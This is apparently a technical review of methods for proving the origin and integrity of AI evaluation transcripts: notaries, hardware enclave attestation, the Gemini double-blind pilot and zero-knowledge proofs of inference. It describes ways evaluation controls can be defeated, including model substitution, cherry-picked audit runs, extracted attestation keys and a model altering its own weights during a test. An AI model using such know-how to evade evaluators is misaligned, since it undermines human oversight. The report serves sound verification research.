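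TLSNotary suggests asking several independent notaries and accepting the result only if enough of them agree. This works well for a bank balance, which should be the same each time, but a chatbot may answer differently in each session, which is also the problem with using a second relay.

Evaluators could instead divide the prompts among the notaries. Suppose the evaluator commits to its 200 prompts, and a randomness beacon then assigns 40 to each of five notaries. If one notary is corrupt and the evaluator wants to invent ten harmful answers, all ten must come from that notary's 40 prompts. With genuine answers, the chance that all ten harmful ones would fall to the same notary is

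5 × (40/200 × 39/199 × … × 31/191) ≈ 0.0000002

or about 1 in 5 million. A reader would have good reason to suspect that notary. However, if the evaluator invented only one answer, the pattern would reveal nothing.

Splitting the notary's role among several organisations within one session would be better, because they would all witness the same answer and none could sign alone. Grigor and colleagues recommend work towards this, but TLSNotary wrote in June 2026 that such a notary was not yet practical.

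### What an honest notary cannot establish

If the notary is honest, a valid record shows that a server with the provider's certificate returned the answer. The certificate itself must be genuine. An evaluator who tricked a certificate authority into issuing one for the provider's address could run a fake service and have the notary witness a real connection to it. Certificate Transparency makes this risky, because the false certificate should appear in a public log where the provider can find it.

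The reader also has to check whose certificate it is. Grigor and colleagues reached most of their models through Anthropic's and Mistral's own services but reached GPT-4o through a service called RedPill, so a notarised record of that session would show only that RedPill returned the answer.

Even with the right certificate, the provider decides which model answers. An Agent Identity Document can name an exact version of Claude, but the notary can confirm only that the response carried that name. Grigor and colleagues treat dishonest providers as out of scope for their system. In the 10-of-200 dispute, the provider could no longer plausibly claim that the evaluator had written the ten answers, but it could still have served a different model from the one it named.

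The paper acknowledges that its scheme also doesn't stop a host from presenting an old proof as new, and suggests timestamps or a randomness beacon to prevent this. An evaluator could put the latest beacon number in an extra header of the web request, so the notary's signature would cover it.

The protocol does not force the evaluator to publish every session. A notary could number the sessions, as a relay numbers its receipts, but it would have to assign each number in step 4, before the evaluator can read the answer. As with a relay, the numbers would not reveal trial runs that the evaluator made over an ordinary connection.

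## Hardware attestation of the code and weights that answered

A notary can show that an answer came from the provider's server, but not which model was running there. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), can provide evidence of which model it was. It is a hardware-protected part of a computer that the computer's owner is not meant to be able to read or alter. If the target system runs inside an enclave, the hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which software the enclave loaded, and that software can add which weights it used. The provider has to cooperate by running its model in the enclave.

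### From the chip to the signed report

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain attestation from the chip upwards. Applied to an evaluation, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key, sk₁, from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over to it: first the firmware, then the operating system, then the program that runs the model. The hashes typically form a chain, mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(layer i)), so a change to any layer changes the final value, m. This value is called the measurement.
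3. Software inside the enclave creates a fresh key pair, sk₂ and pk₂. The private key sk₂ never leaves the enclave.
4. The evaluator sends a nonce n, and the chip signs a report: report = Sign(sk₁, m ‖ pk₂ ‖ n).
5. The evaluator checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that m equals the value it expects for the software it has agreed to trust.
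6. The evaluator uses pk₂ to set up an encrypted session and sends its prompts.

The report has to contain pk₂ because a dishonest provider could otherwise show the evaluator a genuine report from an enclave and then answer the prompts from a different computer. With pk₂ in the report, only the enclave can complete the session.

This is enough to convince the evaluator but not a later reader, because the evaluator could still forge the recording, as with HTTPS. The enclave therefore has to sign each exchange as well:

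s = Sign(sk₂, n ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(request) ‖ H(response))

A reader checks the signature s with the public key pk₂, confirms that pk₂ appears in the attestation report, and checks the report with the manufacturer's certificate. The signature includes a hash of the weights because the program often loads them after the enclave has started, and the measurement m doesn't cover anything loaded that late.

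Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own protection. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that each Blackwell or Hopper GPU has a key fused into it and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU works with an enclave on the main processor, which must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The reader therefore needs one report from the processor and one from the GPU.

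### Why outsiders must be able to rebuild the software

The measurement m is just a long number. To link it to source code, someone has to build the program from that code and check whether the result has the same measurement. This often fails with ordinary software, because a build may include details that change the hash, such as the time and the folder names on the builder's computer. A reproducible build leaves these details out, so everyone who starts from the same source gets exactly the same file.

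Trask and colleagues write that without a reproducible build, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which software. If the build is reproducible, readers can leave the rebuilding to an auditor or another party they trust, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

Someone also has to read the source code, because the measurement only identifies the software the enclave loaded. If that software lets an administrator log in, the administrator can change it after the chip has signed the report. The software could also hash one set of weights and run another. The measurement would still be genuine, and only reading the source would reveal the substitution.

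Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, because the processor's firmware is closed. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't install a special version to deceive one victim. In the 2026 pilot that their paper reports, outsiders also could not reproduce a higher layer, the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys.

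Outsiders can't rebuild a proprietary model's weights either, so a hash of the weights is useful only if the reader can compare it with another hash, such as one the provider published when it released the model or the one ordinary customers receive with their answers.

### Three protocols for an attested audit

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a complete system of this kind at the University of Cambridge. They assume that the provider won't hand over its weights, that the auditor won't show the provider its test questions, and that both have to use someone else's computer. In each protocol, the enclave first creates a key pair and publishes an attestation that contains the public key. The parties check the attestation, then encrypt their material so that only the enclave can read it.

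**Prepare** is an optional step for models that are too big for the enclave used in the audit. The provider uploads its model M, and the enclave makes a smaller copy, M′, by rounding the weights to fewer bits, a process called quantisation. It then attests to both hashes:

A₁ = Attest(H(M), H(M′))

The attestation goes into a transparency log, where anyone can see that M′ came from M.

**Audit** runs the test. The provider uploads M′, and the auditor uploads its code and questions. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps either side's code from interfering with the rest, and releases a single overall result, R:

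A₂ = Attest(H(M′), H(audit code and questions), R)

According to the paper's text, this attestation binds the result to the model and the audit, but the pseudocode omits the result, R, from the attested data, presumably by mistake. An implementation that copied the pseudocode would let someone publish a false score alongside a genuine attestation.

**Inference** is for people who use the model afterwards. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The provider loads its model, and the enclave shuts down if the hash doesn't match. The user then sends an encrypted prompt p and receives the response x together with

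A₃ = Attest(H(M), p, x, R)

This record links the model, prompt, response and audit result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could take it to a regulator to show that the audit had missed something.

The evaluator in the 10-of-200 dispute could do the same. If it published its ten harmful answers with an A₃ for each, the provider could not plausibly claim that the evaluator had invented them or that a different model had produced them. The provider would have to argue that the hardware or the enclave's software had failed. Attestation also helps check that a developer deploys the same system it showed to a certifier, a problem Evans and colleagues raised in 2021, because the enclave does not load any other weights.

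A₃ has no nonce or timestamp because the paper leaves out protection against replayed records, so a real system would have to add them. It also has no separate field for the temperature or the system prompt, so these would have to be part of the measured software or the attested prompt. The provider would also have to move its filters into the enclave, because a filter outside it can't read the encrypted conversation.

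The Prepare step leaves another gap, because A₁ shows that M′ is a rounded copy of M but not that the two give the same answers. When Schnabl and colleagues compared copies of one model outside the enclave, a 4-bit copy gave toxic responses to 12 of 500 prompts and an 8-bit copy to 11. The paper doesn't report how many prompts drew toxic responses from both copies, which is what matters in a dispute about ten particular answers.

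Running the whole audit in an enclave helps with completeness, because R covers every question and nobody can drop the uninteresting answers from it. But the computer's operator controls its network connection and can block results from leaving, so they could run the audit several times and release only the best result. As with unopened commitments, a registry that lists each audit before it starts would reveal the missing ones.

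### What the Cambridge prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which has no GPU. They ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; XSum, which asks for summaries; and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the same copy on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

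| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

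A token is a piece of text about four characters long. With 500 questions, chance can easily move an MMLU score by two points, so the table gives no reason to think the enclave made the model less accurate. The GPU's higher score is probably a real difference, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the GPU version's greater precision and its different limit on input length.

From these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12). The paper gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the 4-core run without an enclave (2.61 ÷ 0.12). The correct figure combines two separate costs:

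2.2 (adding the enclave) × 21.7 (using a processor instead of a GPU) ≈ 48

Even the 2.2 comes mostly from the price of the machine rather than from encryption. The enclave needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour, but it ran only about 10 per cent slower than the same number of cores without one. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a similar slowdown in Intel's processor enclaves, where models of 7 to 70 billion weights lost less than 10 per cent of their throughput (text produced per second).

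Running a small evaluation in the enclave costs little but takes hours. If the 200 answers had 250 tokens each, the enclave would produce them for $2.90 in about seven and a half hours, while the GPU would produce them for 6 cents in four minutes. The bigger problem is that the enclave was too small for the models people argue about. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with GPU enclaves might cost as little as five times as much as an ordinary run, and later measurements suggest it would cost even less.

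### What GPU enclaves cost now

A GPU in confidential mode calculates almost as fast as usual. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured 99.8 per cent of normal speed on NVIDIA's B300 for the multiplications that make up most of a model's work. The delay comes from moving data. A GPU normally can't read the processor enclave's memory directly, so software encrypts the data, places it in a shared area and decrypts it on the other side. Every transfer, however small, adds a fixed delay.

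Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced part of this delay on the B200 to the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common program sends about 185 of them each time it produces the next token for a batch of requests, which adds 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of the delay. In a simplified test, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the processor sent the instructions separately and 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle.

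The overhead therefore depends heavily on the software, and published figures differ widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports results from Anonym, a part of Mozilla, on a rented cloud machine.

| GPU | Measured by | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | *Confidential LLM Inference* | 4–8% |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | 15.0% (7-billion-weight model) and 17.5% (30-billion) |
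| B300 | Yin and Wang | 13–27% |
| B200, one GPU, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 34–39% |
| B200, tuned software | Asad and Grunseid | 1–3% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, which they calculated by dividing the difference in speed by the slower speed. The table divides it by the normal speed, as Asad and Grunseid do. Users also waited 21.8 and 27.8 per cent longer for the first word of an answer. Wang and colleagues advise setting aside 15 to 25 per cent more capacity. They had switched off Secure Boot, a check on which software may start, so they do not claim that their setup was fully secure.

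The lowest figures come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells this kind of computing. Yin and Wang's employer, Phala, also sells it but reports much higher losses. The 1–3 per cent is best read as what a skilled team can reach rather than what a provider would get at first.

Asad and Grunseid didn't time attestation or enclave startup. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its attestation layer added no measurable delay to a model's answers, compared with the same confidential machine without the layer. It also found that confidential mode adds relatively more overhead for short inputs and small batches, so the relative overhead will be highest for an evaluator that sends short prompts one at a time. Loading a model can also be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-weight model with the standard software, and 8.4 seconds with their own loader.

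None of this is a serious obstacle to an evaluation. If confidential mode cut throughput by 40 per cent, the four-minute run would take about seven minutes. A provider with millions of customers has more reason to hesitate, because even a 3 per cent loss means buying more GPUs, so it might use enclaves only for customers who ask. An evaluator would then learn which model answered its own prompts, but not whether other customers get the same one.

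Some commercial services already run models this way. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes one from Microsoft's Azure that publishes the versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. Bicakci proposes enclaves for public agencies that use AI to score grant applications. For each application, the enclave would sign a record of the original file, the cleaned-up text that went to the model, the model and scoring rules, the time and the output. The same record would suit an evaluation in which one AI model grades another's answers, since the grader's instructions also affect the score. Bicakci stresses that attestation doesn't show that a score is fair or correct.

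### Who the reader still has to trust

The reader first has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer issues the certificates, so it could vouch for a false enclave, and it also writes the closed firmware. With a GPU enclave, the reader has to trust both the CPU's maker and NVIDIA. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

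When a model needs several B300 GPUs, the machine's operator runs the software that controls the links between them. Yin and Wang found that the attestation doesn't yet cover that software or its settings, so a reader can't verify them from the signed reports. The links themselves can still be encrypted.

The cloud company is the second party. Trask and colleagues argue that it would have to collude with the hardware manufacturer to cheat. That requirement is a reasonable safeguard when the two are separate companies, but in the Cambridge prototype Amazon supplied both the Nitro hardware and the cloud.

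The reader also relies on whoever wrote the enclave's software and whoever checked it. A flaw in any layer could let someone change the answers without changing the measurement. After a flaw is found, the manufacturer or developer can release a new version, and readers can reject reports from the old one. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that a cloud administrator could exploit, and lists the lowest firmware value that a reader should accept for each affected processor. AMD released the first fixes in December 2025, so the attestation for a transcript from November 2025 can't rule out that the administrator used the flaw.

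Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers and letting each reader decide which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, since the weights and test questions would be in several enclaves and an attacker would need to break only one. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to trust any manufacturer, but they are far too slow for routine use with large models.

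### When the provider owns the machine

SC Media reported that researchers with physical access to current Intel and AMD hardware have extracted its attestation keys. This also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA GPUs that depend on those processors. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran, and the report would pass all the reader's checks.

The manufacturers don't regard this as a fault they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the research applies to its recent server processors and repeats that such physical attacks are outside the protection it promises. AMD takes the same position, according to SecurityWeek. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces a fix for a different flaw that also requires physical access. Intel advises people who rely on attestations to check how well the machines are physically protected.

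Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data is on it. This division of labour is sensible for the usual customer. A hospital that rents a computer from a large cloud company mainly worries about hackers and curious administrators, and can reasonably expect the cloud company to keep its buildings locked.

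In the 10-of-200 dispute, the provider is one of the two parties under suspicion, and it may own the data centre, which would give it full physical access to the hardware. If it extracted an attestation key, it could serve a cautious model to the evaluator and attest that the public one had answered. An attestation from the provider's own machine proves little more than an ordinary signature if the provider is willing to do that.

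Still, most substitutions would probably not involve that much effort. If staff sent the evaluator's traffic to the wrong version by mistake, the hash would reveal it. An employee who could change the software but not enter the data centre would be unable to fake the report. And if a company extracted keys from its own processors to deceive an evaluator and an employee later told the press, the company would struggle to claim it was an accident.

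The machine is better kept by a third party that neither side controls. Moving it to the evaluator's office wouldn't solve the problem, because the evaluator could then extract the key and attest to ten answers it had invented, and might also be able to steal the weights. The reader needs evidence that the third party has the machine. Intel says that owners can identify the machines they control by the certificates they hold, so a cloud company could confirm that a report came from one of its own computers. The reader should also check who owns shares in the cloud company and which companies it owns shares in, since some of the largest cloud companies have invested in the AI developers that rent from them.

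## Evaluations run inside enclaves in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined ran a small trial of evaluation inside an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). In August 2026, Google announced that it was working with two outside evaluators to test one of its Gemini models in an enclave. Both projects were mainly meant to keep information secret, not to prove where a transcript came from.

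Developers guard a model's weights because training is expensive and a stolen model could be misused. The most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Evaluators worry that their prompts will leak into training data. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to letting a student see the exam paper in advance. An evaluator with its own copy of the weights could keep its prompts to itself, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights for this purpose.

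### The 2024 trial

In the 2024 trial, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential data (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation.

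The participants wanted to know whether two organisations could agree on a computation that neither could see in full. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the model and data into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people spent about 96 per cent of the time preparing and approving the work. The researchers had also planned to assess how long each organisation took to get internal permission, but they give no figure.

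In the trial, the person writing the test could see the model's whole architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2, but a developer would not accept it for a commercial model. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

### How PySyft gets two sides to agree

Both projects used PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software for working with data that its owner won't hand over. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes another use, a study of a language model's non-public training data. In the version that Trask and colleagues set out for evaluations, the procedure is as follows:

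1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test, and one of them rents the enclave. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special rights.
2. Each side checks the attestation of the software that the enclave has loaded.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its model or benchmark, with the right format but invented contents. The other side uses the mock to write and test its code.
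4. Both sides upload the real material over encrypted connections. The developer supplies the weights and the inference code, which turns a prompt into an answer. The evaluator supplies the prompts and the code for running and analysing the test.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side they chose beforehand.

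This setup depends on the review in step 5. The LessWrong post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that an enclave runs the agreed code faithfully even if that code sends the prompts to the developer.

Reviewing the code is simple if nobody minds showing it. Two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer can read a short public program, check that the enclave has loaded it, and enter their bank balances. In an evaluation, though, the code may be a trade secret, so PySyft lets each side redact parts of its code.

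Inference code is made up of basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which usually come from public libraries like PyTorch. The developer's secret is how it combines them. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the lines the developer has blacked out call only operations on an agreed list, none of which can reach the network. The evaluator can't read those lines but knows they can't send its prompts anywhere. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

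This protects the prompts, but it doesn't show the evaluator what the hidden code computes. A few permitted additions could make the model less likely to give a harmful answer, and the evaluator would see only that the code had done some arithmetic.

### The Gemini pilot

The pilot announced on 27 August 2026 used real secrets. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had called the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The partners describe the model as "frontier-class", which is too strong a term for the cheapest version of a model family that was already more than a year old. The model was conveniently small enough to fit on one GPU.

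AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, ran the first evaluation. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private prompts to try to get the same model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts either evaluator used.

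The enclave was a single machine in Google Cloud with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. Google loaded the weights when the enclave started. AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses to them.

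AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's own pilot report by Carly Tryens. The public never saw a score, so outsiders learned from the pilot that two organisations could run such a test, but not how safe the model was.

All the first-hand accounts come from organisations that took part. Half of the 30 people named on the joint technical report list Google as an affiliation, including Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free API use from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

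### What AVERI accepted on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the design. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from operations in public libraries would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's proprietary code stayed in. AVERI could not inspect all of that code, and syft-restrict could not check all of it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this, and for that code it had to rely on Google rather than the tool to keep the prompts from leaking.

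In the 2026 pilot, nobody outside Google could reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, though Google publishes its source code and the expected measurements. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Because Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that declared the enclave genuine, it might have been able to cheat without help from Intel or NVIDIA. The usual argument for enclaves is that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. The 2024 trial was better in this respect, because neither Microsoft nor NVIDIA supplied the model or the test.

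Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This overstates the pilot's protection against a deliberate attempt by Google as a company to see them. The pilot protects much better against accidents, such as an engineer copying logged prompts into a training set, and preventing accidental leaks was a large part of the project's purpose.

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a highly capable model tried to alter its weights or the software around it during a test, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Catching such a change would require a further check while the test was running, because the measurement they describe covers the software as it loads.

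### Secret prompts and disputed answers

Suppose AVERI had published ten harmful answers from its run and Google had denied that Gemini gave them. Google would have had no log to confirm or contradict the answers, because the pilot's purpose was to keep the prompts and responses hidden from Google.

AVERI would have little evidence to show a third party either. Trask and colleagues describe a signed hash of the enclave's software, but they don't mention a signature on any individual response. As with HTTPS, encryption alone would not show a third party that AVERI had left the answers unchanged. The table lists the evidence each side would have, based on that description.

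| Claim | What AVERI would know | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The answers came from the enclave | Only AVERI's word |
| Integrity | It decrypted the answers itself | Only AVERI's word |
| Time | When it ran the test | Google's record of approving the run |
| Context | The code it approved, apart from what it couldn't inspect | The same code, if both sides published it |
| Identity of the model | Which model Google said it had loaded | Google's statement |
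| Completeness | How many prompts it sent | How many runs Google says it approved |

The approvals help a little with completeness. The developer has to approve the code for each job, so an evaluator can't repeat the whole test ten times without the developer knowing. However, a single job could put every prompt to the model ten times.

The enclave provides weaker evidence of the model's identity than one might expect. The technical report doesn't mention a published hash of the weights or a comparison with the weights that served Gemini's customers. It also doesn't say whether the enclave contained the public service's filters and system prompt. Because the developer has to upload the model, it always knows about the test and could choose a more cautious version. Secret prompts would stop a developer from tuning its model to the questions, but not from submitting many variants and announcing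 only the best result, as providers could on Chatbot Arena.

The general design would help even less in a dispute than the pilot did. In the report's diagram, the enclave sends the evaluator only the overall results and is then shut down. Under that design, AVERI would have received a count of ten harmful answers but not the answers themselves, and nobody could have recovered them afterwards.

Secrecy and proof are compatible, however, if the enclave signs a commitment to the transcripts before it shuts down. For a test with 200 prompts, the agreed code could build a Merkle tree from all 200 exchanges, each with its own random value, and sign the root R:

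s = Sign(sk₂, n ‖ H(weights) ‖ R ‖ 200)

Here sk₂ is the enclave's private key, as before. Both sides would get s, but only the evaluator would get the transcripts and random values. The developer would learn nothing about the prompts from R. If the evaluator later published ten answers, it would include the hashes that link each one to R. A reader could then check that the enclave had recorded exactly those answers, even without the developer's logs.

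The evaluator would still have to reveal the ten prompts, which would spoil them for future tests, but it could keep the other 190 secret. This loss is acceptable for a benchmark like AILuminate, which has reserve prompts so that MLCommons can replace old ones. A government testing for dangerous biological knowledge might not want to publish even one prompt, but it could show the ten exchanges to a court in private.

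An attestation verified by Google is strong evidence that the evaluator did not invent the answers, because Google would have to disown its own service to deny them. It is much weaker evidence for a reader who suspects Google of substituting a model.

### The speed figure

Trask and colleagues state that the enclave reduces computing speed by less than 5 per cent. They took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and did not measure it in the pilot. The 2024 trial also relied on an outside source for it. The figure is plausible for one H100, but other researchers have measured larger losses on the same chip.

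Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran a trial with a much larger model, GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight H200 GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the model took 6.7 per cent longer in confidential mode. Another test in the same setup showed an increase of 11.1 per cent. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used.

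Pour Demain also wanted evaluators to see inside the model, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies the model's internal values as it runs. With the tool on, GLM-5.1 took 33.4 per cent longer in confidential mode than outside it, mainly because vllm-lens has to stop instructions to the GPU from being bundled.

In the more detailed test, a run with neither confidential mode nor vllm-lens took 0.445 seconds, while a run with both took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of the increase came from vllm-lens, since a run with it but without confidential mode took 1.567 seconds. Even the slowest setup would be fast enough for a few hundred prompts.

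### Lawyers and code reviewers

People's time is the main constraint. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck, though they don't say how many hours the Gemini pilot took. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) similarly says that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as technical systems that can grow. Demand for this scrutiny may rise soon, since MINT Research reports that from 2028 an Illinois law will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance.

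A review of another Google system gives an idea of how much work careful checking can take. Private AI Compute runs AI requests from phones in Google's cloud and aims to keep them as private as if the phone had handled them itself. Google hired NCC Group, a security company, to examine it in 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project:

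| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Overall architecture | 21 |
| Encryption and attestation between the system's parts | 20 |
| Selected components, including the transparency log and the controls on outgoing data | 44 |
| Summary for the public | 15 |

The consultants' review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based enclave platform that the system runs on. They found several flaws, including one, which they rated hard to exploit, that might let an attacker use timing to identify a user under particular conditions.

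Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. Google designs the AI chips, and one of its central servers determines which enclaves the others should accept. The Gemini pilot avoided the first problem by using Intel and NVIDIA chips, but Google still verified the attestation.

Private AI Compute is a large consumer service, so an enclave for a single evaluation should need less checking. Evaluators could also share the work of review by using the same software. If 50 evaluations ran on one reviewed version, a review of 100 person-days would come to two person-days per evaluation. Outsiders could rely on that review only if the software had a reproducible build.

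## Cryptographic proofs and recomputation of the answer

An enclave's record is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signed it, but evidence about the computation itself doesn't require trusting a chip maker. A provider can attach a mathematical proof that certain weights produced an answer, or it can commit to some of the model's internal values while answering and reveal them on demand. Someone who has the weights can also run the prompt again and compare the results.

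*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running would be commercially useful and appears feasible with current methods. Developers themselves have reason to want such a proof, since it could reveal tampering by an insider.

### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, C = Commit(W). With each answer it then supplies a proof, π, of this statement:

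y = F(W, x, r), where W are the weights behind C

Here x is everything fed into the model, r is the seed (the number that determines its random choices), y is the answer, and F is the exact series of calculations that turns x into y. Anyone who has C, x, r and y can check π without seeing W. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing about W. Most proposals use a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the checker can verify without exchanging messages with the prover.

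It may seem odd that checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose that A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest provider claims that the last number is 51. The checker picks two random numbers, u and v, and compares two results for the second row:

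- from the claimed product: 43u + 51v
- from A × (B × (u, v)): 43u + 50v

These agree only if v is zero. If the checker draws v from two billion possible values, it will miss the error about once in two billion tries. The check saves nothing on matrices this small, but for two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns it takes about 300 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a trillion.

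Real proof systems build on the same idea. The provider must fix its claim before it learns the random numbers, so the software derives those numbers by hashing what the provider has already committed to. The checker uses the commitment in place of the weights. For steps that aren't multiplications, the provider proves that each result appears in an agreed table.

A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to make. Each token passes through all the weights of an ordinary model, and the prover has to account for every multiplication and every rounding. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates that for one 16,384-token text passing through a model with 32 billion weights, the prover must commit to about 600 billion numbers and look up about 700 billion table entries.

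Proofs took longer for larger versions of GPT-2 in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). Using 32 processor threads, a proof for 16 tokens took 104 seconds for the small version, 222 for the medium and 526 for the large. The large version has about six times as many weights as the small one and took about five times as long. Longer texts also took more time, but going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the time by only about 1.8.

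### The first proofs for evaluations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, present their work as the first complete demonstration of such proofs for evaluating arbitrary models. The provider runs its private model on a benchmark and publishes four things for each question:

(xᵢ, f(xᵢ), πᵢ, H(W))

The provider publishes each question with its answer, a proof and a hash of the weights. A reader checks the proofs, confirms that the hash is the same throughout, and works out the score. A provider that wants to keep the answers private can instead combine everything into a single proof of the score.

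The models were small, and included classifiers for handwritten digits, part of an image generator, and the language model nanoGPT. For the simplest digit classifier, the proofs for the whole test set took up less than 100 megabytes. In this system, a language model needs a separate proof for every token, but the provider can generate the answer first and then make the proofs in parallel.

The same separation allows a strategy that South and colleagues call "predict, then prove", in which the customer gets the answer immediately and the proof later, or only on request. In the 10-of-200 dispute, a court could demand proofs for just the ten harmful answers. If the provider supplied them, they would show that the committed model gives those answers to those prompts.

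A missing proof would be harder to interpret. South and colleagues treat it as a failed challenge, but even an honest provider can't produce a proof for an answer that the evaluator invented. The court would still need a signature or a notarised record to show that the provider had sent the answer.

If anyone can download a model's weights, a valid proof doesn't show that the transcript came from the provider, because the evaluator could have made the proof on its own computer.

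### Proving times in late 2026

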